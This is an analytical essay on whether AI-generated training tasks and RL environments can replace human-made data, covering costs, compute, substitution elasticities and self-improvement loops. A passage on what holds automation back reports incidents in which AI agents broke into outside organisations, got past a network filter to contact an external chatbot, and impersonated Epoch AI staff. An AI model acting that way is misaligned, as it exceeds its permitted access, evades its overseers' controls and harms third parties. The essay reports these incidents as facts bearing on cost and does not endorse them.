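Human-made tasks can be flawed too. Wang and colleagues point out that WebArena, τ²-bench and SWE-bench all needed revisions because their graders had misjudged some answers. SWE-bench uses real bug reports and tests written by the projects' own developers, but a developer who writes a test for one fix has little reason to make it accept every other good fix. People had to select the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for clearer descriptions and more reliable grading.

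The share of bad tasks that an audit finds depends on which tasks the auditors choose. Suppose 100 tasks in a set of 1,000 are impossible, and a model solves 60% of the others. It fails 460 tasks, including all 100 impossible ones, so auditors who look only at failures will find that about 22% are faulty, compared with 10% of the whole set. Checking only failures is a sensible way to find bad tasks, but it gives a poor estimate of how common they are.

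The same problem affects generated tasks. The 4-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues trained never solved 27% of its tasks, which they treat as a sign that the tasks are challenging. But their judges estimated that 11.5% to 14% of tasks are impossible. If that estimate is right, impossible tasks could make up around half of those the model never solved.

Model-written graders can come fairly close to human-written ones in some areas. In *CLI-Universe*, model-written tests agreed with the reference tests of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work, on 91% of sampled tasks. Faults in the reference tests may explain some of the disagreement on the other 9%.

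### Fields without cheap checks

A program can check whether code passes a test, but not whether the code is well designed. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that many solutions may pass the tests, but some make better engineering trade-offs than others. Tests also limit the size of tasks. *Tev* notes that most generated software tasks are about the size of a single change to a project, because a fixed set of tests has to cover everything the grader checks.

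Graders can check some parts of office work. MiMo's graders use code to check database values and file formats, and models to judge open-ended content. GLM-5's developers render generated slides and check their layout. Neither method can reliably determine whether a presentation would persuade its audience. DeepSeek's trip planner can verify that a hotel is within budget, but not that the traveller would enjoy the trip.

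When quality is a matter of judgment, even people often disagree about it. The two people who compared summaries for Banerjee and colleagues agreed only 60% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers reported 63% agreement on their own helpfulness data. A developer can train on such judgments, but it can't easily tell a grader's mistake from a difference in taste.

Other fields lack both an environment and a grader that take little compute. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) argues that generated code can serve as the environment only where a program can fully specify it, which rules out an accurate copy of a live search engine. A model can instead simulate the environment's responses, which covers more fields but is less reliable because the simulator can return made-up results.

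### How capable must a model be?

In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, Greenblatt guessed that a model could build good environments mostly by itself, with people offering suggestions, once it could complete 24-hour tasks at least 80% of the time. He reasoned that human engineers probably need a few days to create a high-quality new class of environments. He expected models to reach this level around 2028 but said he was unsure of the numbers.

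The guess fits his other forecast fairly well. Extrapolating the trend, he expected that in three years models would complete half of the easily checked tasks that take a professional a month. If a model fails at a constant rate over time, 80% reliability at 24 hours equals 50% reliability at about 75 hours. A working month has about 160 hours, so on this assumption models would pass his threshold slightly before the three years were up. They would take longer if they have particular trouble working reliably.

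The systems described here don't show that models have already passed it. People designed the process for making and checking each class of task, and models then produced thousands of examples. The 20 hours of labour for SWE-smith, for instance, did not include inventing the method. In September 2026, a year after Greenblatt's post, DeepSeek still described V4.1-Flash's ability to construct tasks as "far from perfect". But V4.1-Flash is relatively small, and the largest companies may have better models.

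But a developer can automate most of the work with a model that falls short of the threshold. Greenblatt expected substantial gains before then and saw no reason for a sudden jump. Splitting the job into short steps and checking each one also lowers the reliability a model needs. In the Agent World Model pipeline, three main stages each succeeded on the first attempt in 87% to 88% of cases. If failures were independent, only 68% of environments would have passed all three without a retry. The researchers ran the code and sent errors back, and each stage needed an average of 1.13 attempts.

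This works only for errors that the check can detect. Running the code reveals crashes, but most of the finished environments still had bugs. The model has to avoid those bugs the first time or a person has to find them, so Greenblatt's threshold matters most in fields where checking is hardest.

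## Why is the pressure to automate AI development rising?

Developers can use the break-even rule to decide whether to generate data or buy it, but the quantities in the rule change as models improve. For a fixed task, attempts get cheaper and succeed more often every year, so generating data becomes more economical. But developers move on to harder tasks as their models improve, and those need longer attempts. Much of the disagreement about whether AI is getting cheaper comes from confusing the cost of a fixed task with the cost of the increasingly hard tasks developers take on.

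### Is AI getting cheaper?

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025, according to *The Price of Progress* by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025). They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest price on the market, then measured how fast the cost fell among the models that gave the best score for the money. They attribute about a factor of 3 a year to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper chips and stronger competition. Costs fell fastest for high scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the cost fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest range of scores and 1.7 for the lowest.

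Over the same period, running the best available models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because they were larger and reasoned at greater length. The cost of reaching a fixed score can fall while the cost of running the best model rises. Suppose it costs $100 to run a benchmark on this year's best model. If the cost of a fixed score falls sevenfold in a year and the cost of running the best model rises fivefold, then next year the same score will cost about $14, while the new best model will cost $500 to run and score higher. Gundlach and colleagues also found that progress on GPQA Diamond was about half as fast when they held the cost of running the benchmark fixed.

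Prices per token have fallen much more slowly. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) followed individual models from January 2025 to July 2026 and found that their list prices fell by about 7% a year, because companies seldom cut the price of a model already on sale. After adjusting for the rising capability of the models on the market, Zhu estimates that prices fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from roughly 10% to 59%. The adjusted price did not fall between January and July 2026.

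A factor of 5 to 10 is a fall of 80% to 90%, so the gap between the two papers is large. But Zhu tracks prices per token across the whole market, while Gundlach and colleagues track the cheapest way to reach a given score. The second measure is closer to the position of a developer that generates its own data, because it can choose the cheapest model that does the job. However, Gundlach and colleagues' data end in 2025, and Zhu's flat result for 2026 is a reason not to assume that the same rate continues.

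The price per completed task would be the most useful measure here, but it is also the least settled. Zhu reported a result on it in the August version but withdrew it in the November revision because the data could not show whether the price had fallen or risen. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all earlier months. Zhu also cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of completing tasks at a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Zhu's data include only 14 of the 87 models behind that estimate, so they neither support nor refute it.

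### Longer attempts and harder tasks

Newer models can often do the same work with fewer tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. The cost fell only threefold, so the price per token nearly tripled. A threefold fall in eight months is a little over fivefold a year, at the low end of the range that Gundlach and colleagues found.

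Epoch AI was responding to Toby Ord, who argues that RL improves models mainly by letting them make good use of longer outputs. Unlike training, which developers pay for once, long outputs add to the cost every time the model runs. Epoch AI agrees that this is expensive at first but replies that the cost of any given ability soon falls. This reply is convincing for customers, who can wait a year for a cheaper model. The falling cost is less help to a developer, who wants rollouts on tasks that its newest model can barely do.

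Spending more on each attempt can still save money if it raises the success rate enough. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) tested coding agents at several levels of reasoning effort. When agents worked from the original report of one bug, the solve rate rose from 47% at low effort to 99% at high effort. If checking is free, the higher effort saves money as long as each attempt costs less than 2.1 times as much. If checking is expensive, higher effort can save money even above that limit, because fewer attempts need to be checked. Clearer, more structured descriptions of the same bug raised the average solve rate to 99.6%, so better writing helped as much as more reasoning. Most other success rates in the experiment were already near 100%, and in those cases extra effort only adds cost.

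In RL, developers also replace tasks that have become easy, which cancels out much of the rise in success rates. Pass rates in a training run can therefore stay about the same from year to year while each rollout gets longer.

In the earlier example, an attempt cost $20, a check cost $30 and the human-made alternative cost $500, so the break-even success rate was 10%. If attempts became five times cheaper and the task stayed the same, the rate would fall to 6.8%. If the developer moved to a harder task where attempts cost $100, it would rise to 26%, unless the human-made alternative also became more expensive. At $1,300 for the alternative, the rate would be 10% again. Even if attempts were free, the $30 check would keep the break-even rate at 6% for a task with a $500 alternative.

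The pressure to automate depends heavily on the cost of human-made training data, which is an hourly wage multiplied by the hours a task takes. Advertised rates for experts who write training data run from about $30 to $80 an hour, but there is no good public data on how they have changed over time. The hours are probably increasing. If environments have to double in complexity every six to eight months to stay useful, as Halluminate's chief executive estimates, the human cost of a task will rise steeply even at constant wages. This keeps self-generated data attractive at the frontier, even though model attempts there are getting more expensive.

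### Time, contracts and rivals

Comparing prices leaves out the cost of waiting. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, or about $110 million a day. If 1% of that capacity sat idle because a team was waiting for tasks, the company would lose $1.1 million a day, enough to buy 1,100 tasks at $1,000 each. This is an upper limit, since Anthropic could usually use the chips to serve customers or run another experiment. But the estimate shows why a developer might prefer a mediocre set of tasks today to a better one in six weeks.

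Long-term computing contracts add to the pressure. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion of long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing. Companies can't cancel most contracts of this kind, so another batch of rollouts uses computing capacity that could have gone to other work but adds little to total spending, whereas each additional expert increases it.

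Researchers are also scarce relative to chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) collected estimates that staff numbers at frontier developers grew by a factor of 2 to 3 a year between 2023 and 2025, while the total supply of AI chips grew by a factor of about 3.3 a year. If a developer's own chips grew at the same rate as the total, hiring alone could not keep up, and the number of chips per employee rose by 10% to 65% a year.

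Competition adds to the pressure to automate. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus, that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop" and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. Anthropic uses the phrase in *When AI builds itself* for a future in which agents can build and train models themselves. Companies describe risks in strong terms in a prospectus because investors may sue over the ones they leave out, so the claim is better evidence of what Anthropic intends to do than of what would happen if it didn't close the loop.

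Secrecy is a weaker reason to automate. Generating tasks in-house keeps them away from vendors that also supply rivals, but rivals can still distil the finished model. Mint reports that Anthropic attributes 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue to customers who were breaking its terms of service. That would be about $1.7 to $2.3 billion of the $33 billion it took in over the first nine months. These customers probably include other developers that train on Claude's answers.

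### How much goes on staff and how much on compute?

Compute has made up most of AI development costs for years. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) studied four models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, and counted experiments as well as the final training run. Chips and other hardware made up 47–67% of the cost, research and development staff 29–49%, and energy 2–6%. Hardware and energy together cost between 1 and 2.4 times as much as staff.

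Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish detailed financial accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. Epoch AI took the figures below for both companies from those accounts. Its figures for Anthropic come from press reports and are less certain.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Staff | R&D compute per dollar spent on staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | $3.00 |
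| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | $2.50 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | under $2.9 billion | over $1.40 |

The figure for Anthropic's staff is a maximum because it includes all costs other than compute. The table also counts every employee, while Cottier and colleagues counted only those in research and development. The shift towards compute at the Chinese companies is therefore larger than it looks, though lower salaries in China may explain part of the shift.

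Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, more than the $7.3 billion it spent in all of 2025. Its revenue of $16.3 billion and operating loss of $693 million imply operating costs of about $17 billion, so compute was just over half of those costs. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees and, at its third-quarter rate, spends roughly $7.5 million a year on compute for each of them.

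Much of that compute serves customers. If research and development still takes 60% of it, as in 2025, Anthropic's research compute costs about $24 billion a year. At an assumed average of $1 million per employee, all its staff would cost $5.3 billion, or 18% of combined spending on staff and research compute. Stock awards could push the staff cost well above that, but saving on salaries is still probably not the main reason to automate. A company in this position gains more if automation gets better or faster results from its research compute.

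Less is public about OpenAI. Its costs in 2025 were $34 billion, and close to half of that went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relays press reports of the audited accounts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* says OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Barber and Denain cite a projection of $19 billion for research and development, which would be 38% of that commitment.

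### Can compute replace researchers?

The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers. Suppose a developer spends $50 on each, and the price of compute halves while wages stay the same.

| Elasticity | Compute per researcher | Share of budget spent on compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 33% |
| 1 | 2 times as much | 50% |
| 2.58 | 6 times as much | 75% |

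If the price of compute halves and the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers is 0, the developer spends less on compute because each researcher needs a fixed amount. At an elasticity of 1, the developer buys twice as much compute and its budget shares stay the same. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and the developer shifts its spending towards whichever has become cheaper. Below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve. At 0.5, for example, if the two inputs start out equally important, even unlimited compute could at most double the output of the same staff.

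Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity between research compute and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024, and fitted the equation

ln(compute / staff) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

where σ is the elasticity. This gave 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes. Compute had become far cheaper relative to wages, and companies had bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose.

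Another estimate measured compute in experiments instead of operations. Researchers often need to test ideas on models close to the size of the best current ones, and those models keep growing. If the price of an operation halves but a useful experiment needs four times as many operations, the experiment costs twice as much. By this measure, compute had become more expensive relative to wages, yet companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to it. They would do that only if researchers couldn't manage without it. The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one was statistically no different from 0, which makes compute and researchers look like almost perfect complements.

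The data are not good enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for the same company and year, in which only 10% of research and development compute went to final training runs, which would make research compute nine times training compute. If the true ratio stayed constant, getting it wrong would change only the constant in the equation, but if it changed over the decade, both versions' estimates could be badly wrong.

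Economists have often assumed a value for the elasticity of substitution instead of estimating it. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumes an elasticity of 1 between scientists and compute, then tests how much the results depend on it. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the existing estimates inconclusive. None of those estimates measures substitution between rollouts and the experts who write tasks, which could have quite a different elasticity.

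### How much work have models taken over?

Almost all the figures on this come from the developers. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Flags Risks Of Humans Losing Control Over AI Systems* reports that Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, compared with a few percent before early 2025. By September the share was 90%, according to the prospectus.

Anthropic's figures for output per engineer are harder to interpret. In mid-2026 it said its engineers were shipping eight times as much code as in earlier years. According to the prospectus, output per engineer in the third quarter was 45 times the 2024 level. If people wrote 10% of that code, the average engineer would be writing 4.5 times as much by hand as in 2024, on top of supervising Claude. This is hard to believe, so the two prospectus figures probably measure different things. Lines of code are also a poor measure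 of progress, because a model can write long programs where a person would write short ones.

Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, which is meant to measure research as a whole. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings.

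OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can, under human direction, complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But according to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

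In a July 2026 statement quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also said that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. The share must have started below 1%, since it can't exceed 100%, but it could have ended anywhere from a fraction of a percent to nearly 100%.

Estimates of how much faster people work with AI vary widely. Technical workers surveyed by the research organisation METR put their gain at 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic reported a factor of roughly 4 for its own staff using Claude Mythos Preview. Both figures rely on people's impressions. Developers' own tests, summarised by Cunningham and colleagues, show that models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but usually fail at complex debugging.

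In a rare outside check in November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee. The tasks came from a research organisation's work and not from AI development, but the result suggests that people can still be needed to correct the output even when models write a large share of the code.

### What holds automation back?

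Rollouts compete with paying customers for chips. Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic in 2025 show $4.5 billion of revenue from about $2.7 billion of inference compute, or about $1.67 per dollar of compute. This is a company-wide average, well below the factor of three that Greenblatt thought possible for API prices. When a developer is short of chips, it still makes wasted rollouts about two thirds more expensive than the compute alone.

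This competition shows no sign of easing. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that usage was growing faster than compute was getting cheaper and that even record investment was not meeting demand. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the world's chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Yet in November it still said that demand for chips exceeded supply.

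Human review is another limit. Suppose a task takes an expert ten hours, including two for the final review. If models take over the other eight, the expert can finish at most five times as many tasks, however cheap compute becomes. Similarly, an engineer who contributes 45 times as much code in the same working hours can spend only about 2% as long on each line, even with no other duties. People then either check the code much less carefully or leave most of the checking to models.

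Anthropic said in an amended prospectus of 2 November that it did not expect to be able to use Claude safely to develop frontier models without substantial human oversight, according to the Romanian outlet ziare.com's *Anthropic avertizează asupra riscului de a pierde controlul asupra inteligenței artificiale*, citing TechCrunch. It also admitted that it had failed to anticipate significant accelerations in its own development.

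Accidents have already interrupted training. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then began a two-week pause on RL training intended for deployment and held back its largest planned RL run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during its tests, paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run and paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

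A developer that pauses for a few weeks loses more in time than in money, because it can use many of the idle chips to serve customers. But competition leaves developers little time to spare. According to thezvi, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow development unless the whole industry does. OpenAI's pauses did not delay it for long, since Epoch AI was able to test GPT-6.2 Astra by the middle of November.

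The incidents may have a more lasting effect on the price of a rollout, because isolating and monitoring agents adds to the cost of every attempt. The added cost is likely to be highest for long tasks that need web access or other outside tools, which are the tasks where developers most want more data. Such incidents are not confined to the largest developers. In October, agents in an outside company's alignment evaluation probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff.

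## Does self-generated data speed up AI progress?

A better model can make better training data at lower cost, and its developer can use that data to train a still better model. The improved model succeeds at more tasks, so the developer discards fewer attempts. It can also write harder tasks and find more faults in graders. If each round sped up the next enough, AI progress could keep accelerating even without developers adding staff or chips.

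### Why a loop need not run away

Suppose better generated data improves a model by 10 points on some scale. The improved model then makes data that gives its successor a further gain, equal to a fraction g of the first one. The gain after that is g times smaller again, and so on. The total is

10 × (1 + g + g² + g³ + …) = 10 / (1 − g)

At g = 0.5, the total is 20 points, twice the first gain. At g = 0.8, it is 50 points, and it grows without limit only when g reaches 1. So even if every model helped train the next one, the loop might add only a fixed amount to progress.

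The fraction can also change over time, falling if models use up the tasks that are easy to write and check, or rising if they take over work that had been waiting for people to do it.

### How strong is the loop?

Cunningham and colleagues modelled this kind of feedback in September 2026. They asked whether AI progress could be self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep accelerating with staff and compute held constant. Automating all AI research would not guarantee this, because progress at a fully automated company could still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough.

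The main loop in the model has three links. Better algorithms make AI models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1%. Multiplying the three elasticities gives the strength of the loop. If they were 2, 0.3 and 1, a 1% improvement in algorithms would lead to a further improvement of 0.6%. Progress accelerates by itself when the product is above 1, so one low elasticity can prevent this even if the other two are high.

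After allowing for the effect of past discoveries on the difficulty of new ones, the condition becomes

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. (Algorithmic efficiency rises threefold when the same capability takes a third of the training compute.) They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and estimate the last term at 6.5. The middle term then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive.

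Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in speed. That is about 9% per point, compounded, so the loop falls short of the threshold. The fourfold figure is probably too high, according to the paper.

A loop that isn't self-sustaining can still speed up progress a lot. In the model, with training compute held constant, a loop of strength g eventually multiplies the growth in algorithmic efficiency from outside inputs by 1/(1 − g). The table applies this formula to several possible gains in research productivity over the same 16 points. The two lowest gains are the ends of the range in METR's survey of technical workers.

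| Gain in research productivity | Strength of the loop | Eventual effect on the pace of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 1.2 times as fast |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 1.4 times as fast |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 2.3 times as fast |
| about 12 times | 1 | keeps accelerating |

The result depends heavily on the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency, counting every stage of training, grows tenfold a year. If research inputs still grew threefold, the return would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point. The fourfold gain would already exceed that threshold. But research inputs may now be growing faster, since OpenAI reported a very large increase in its use of coding agents. Faster growth in inputs would lower the return and raise the threshold.

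Some evidence suggests the loop is getting stronger. In Anthropic's tests, Claude models released in 2025 made better AI research decisions than human researchers half the time. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and choosing well between research options is only one part of research.

METR found evidence to the contrary in an experiment where agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People could still find improvements for about $2,500 per 1% of extra speed. The agents' results came from a single run, so it is uncertain where their progress levels off. Still, the experiment suggests that running more agents strengthens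 the loop much less than improving each agent does.

Some people expect the remaining human part of the loop to disappear soon. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. If that happens, a shortage of researchers or of experts who write tasks would no longer hold back the loop, although a lack of compute still could. In an August 2025 survey by METR, experts gave a median chance of 20%, and skilled forecasters 8%, that growth in effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. These forecasts are compatible with Clark's, because AI systems could become able to build their successors without progress speeding up that much.

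### Where training data enters the model

In Cunningham and colleagues' model, capability depends on algorithms, training compute and data, so a shortage of data can weaken the loop. A more detailed version adds an economic loop, in which more capable AI models earn more money and developers spend some of it on data.

Self-generated data is a more direct route to faster progress, because an AI system can write new tasks before it generates any revenue. The model doesn't represent this effect separately, but its estimates probably already include some of it. Researchers usually measure algorithmic efficiency as the improvement that growth in compute does not explain. If a developer replaces bad tasks with good generated ones and its next AI system improves on the same compute, this measure counts the improvement as better algorithms.

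The effect could be large. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that most algorithmic progress is progress in data. They think that better filtering of pretraining text probably produces a one-time gain, but that developers may be able to keep expanding post-training data by automating its production. If Millidge is right, self-generated data is already an important part of the measured loop, and adding it as a separate source of acceleration would count it twice.

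### Are better environments already part of the trend?

Ryan Greenblatt thinks better RL environments will be important but will probably not make progress faster than the existing trend. He argues in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* that the trend consists of many advances that each seemed huge to the people working on them. He believes better environments already drove a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. Progress would have slowed without a steady supply of such advances.

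Building environments also takes effort away from other work. If a team could improve a model by 10% through its old work or by 12% through building environments, moving the team would make the model only about two percentage points better than it would otherwise have been. One reader objected that developers are short of people and of chances to test ideas, so they may have neglected something much more valuable than their current work. Greenblatt accepts that this is possible but sees little public evidence for it.

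He also accepts that models building their own environments could accelerate progress, as automating other research could. But he expects this to happen gradually, and he suspects that methods for making data will be less useful than other algorithmic advances for models built several years later. This would lower g in the simple loop, because developers would have to repeat some of the work for each new generation of models.

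Greenblatt's argument is a good reason not to expect a jump from every promising technique. But it relies on past trends, so it can't rule out a loop that was weak in 2025 and becomes much stronger later.

### Does missing data set the pace?

Depue thinks progress will depend on how quickly developers can collect data about the rest of the economy. He calls the internet a one-time subsidy and says models are weakest where the web covers little of the work. In his view, models would be as good at accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as they are at software with comparable training data. He expects the last pieces of data about a job to be especially valuable, since a system that does all of the job is worth much more than one that does 99% of it.

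Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI after eight months, makes a similar argument in The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*. He says that even after watching an expert do a task well, it is hard to know whether another approach would have worked. A record of the expert's work therefore isn't enough for RL, which also needs a way to grade alternatives. Ho says even GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds only about 30% of the time at complex bioinformatics analyses.

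Ho expects developers to spend more than $100 billion on targeted data collection in the coming years, while Depue expects them to spend that much every year by 2030. Depue estimates that they spend $7 billion today, so spending would have to nearly double every year to reach his figure. Ho is developing datasets for sale, so he would benefit if developers agreed with him.

If Depue and Ho are right, self-generated data can't fully solve the problem, because a model can't reliably reconstruct work that nobody recorded. It can still make a limited supply of real data go further. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, estimated how far by training models with up to 14 billion parameters on different mixtures of real and synthetic data. Results began to deteriorate above about 9.4 synthetic environments, 3.4 synthetic tasks or 1.4 synthetic rollouts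 for each real one. They attribute the higher limit for environments to the environments' closer connection with facts outside the model.

A developer with 100 real environments could therefore add about 940 synthetic ones before it needed more real ones. These ratios come from particular methods of generating data, and better methods may raise them.

The need for real data could also fall if models learned more from each example. Depue thinks such advances are too unpredictable to rely on. One of his readers suggested that models could learn on the job inside the companies that hold the data, without the developer receiving it.

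A shortage of data would probably slow AI research less than other work, because AI developers have detailed records of their own code and experiments. They may have enough data to automate much of their own work even if they lack data on accounting or medicine.

### How much more compute does RL need?

Even with enough tasks, RL may become too expensive to drive much more progress. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* compares two charts OpenAI published with o1. Using 100 times as much compute to answer each question raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for RL training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL would take 10,000 times as much training compute. This is roughly consistent with OpenAI's later o3 chart, where a 10,000-fold increase raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

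Ord says these gains took little extra compute because developers started with so little RL. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only about 9%, but if it already uses as much as pretraining, the same increase raises the total 5.5-fold. In October 2025, he thought that most leading developers were approaching this point and that, after one more tenfold increase, further ones would add much more to total compute. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* also predicted that growth in RL compute would slow at about this point, to roughly fourfold a year.

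In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI called the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure thin. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of the o1 charts, and Ord had to estimate the slopes from a few points. Epoch AI also pointed to an experiment in which a newer RL method improved more than twice as fast as GRPO with each tenfold increase in compute. A slope twice as steep would reduce the 10,000-fold requirement to 100-fold. But the experiment used far less compute than o1 or o3, so the difference might not hold at their scale.

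The experiment comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 GPU hours to study how RL improves with compute. For a fixed model and a fixed set of tasks, they found that the results followed an S-shaped curve:

share of the possible gain = 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute used, C_mid is the amount that produces half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, using C_mid produces 50% of the possible gain, using ten times as much produces 91%, and using a hundred times as much produces 99%. The second tenfold increase requires far more compute than the first but adds only eight percentage points.

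The curve, fitted to the first half of a run of 100,000 GPU hours, closely predicted the second half. Many design choices, such as the order of the tasks, mainly changed how quickly the model approached its limit, but others changed the limit itself. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, for example, raised it from a pass rate of 52% to 61%. Model size matters too. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey of the field, reports that a much larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the RL compute.

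More rollouts per problem don't remove the limit either. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that the best number of rollouts per problem rose with the compute budget and then levelled off. On easier problems, 512 rollouts remained best even when they tried as many as 2,048. They say this is expected when the base model and the problem set stay the same.

The experiments by He and colleagues give an idea of what a developer should add instead. They varied the number of environments, tasks and rollouts separately and measured loss, here the negative logarithm of the success rate. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on mathematics and code, the part of the loss that more data could remove was proportional to

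(amount of data)^(−α)

| What the developer doubles | α | Fall in removable loss |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 25% |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 16% |
| Rollouts per task and environment | 0.11 | 7% |

The order was the same in all 21 settings tested, which covered different models, algorithms and kinds of work. New repositories, apps or websites helped more than variations on existing ones. Adding tasks did almost nothing when there were very few environments. With the same compute, two ways of dividing the data budget led to success rates 14 percentage points apart.

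Other work also suggests that the variety of environments matters more than their number. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), each doubling of the number of environments gives a steady gain, but the gains soon level off if the environments are too similar. *EnvFactory* (2026) also reports diminishing returns, based on a larger gain from 50 to 75 environments than from 75 to 85. This is weak evidence, since the first step added more than twice as many environments as the second.

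Ord's estimate is therefore plausible for a developer that keeps the same tasks and methods, but developers change both. Self-generated data helps most if it supplies new kinds of environment, which can raise the limit that more rollouts can't overcome. It is uncertain how far this applies to frontier models. RL can be hard to predict even in much simpler settings. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) made accurate predictions for two games but argue that no scaling law holds for every environment. In one game, the best model size did not always rise with compute.

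### What does measured progress show?

Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index sped up in 2024 and has been fairly steady since. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. A later Epoch AI analysis, with data up to September 2026, puts the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year.

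The timing fits the arrival of reasoning models trained with RL, though it doesn't prove they caused the change. The pace has been steady since then, as Greenblatt expected, with no sign of a general slowdown in the year after Ord's warning. But Ord predicted an end to cheap gains from RL, and developers could have kept up the pace by spending more or improving other parts of training.

A steady pace doesn't show that the feedback loop is weak, either, because new ideas may be getting harder to find while help from AI makes up for it. Developers have also been adding staff and chips quickly, so the index can't show what would happen if they stopped.

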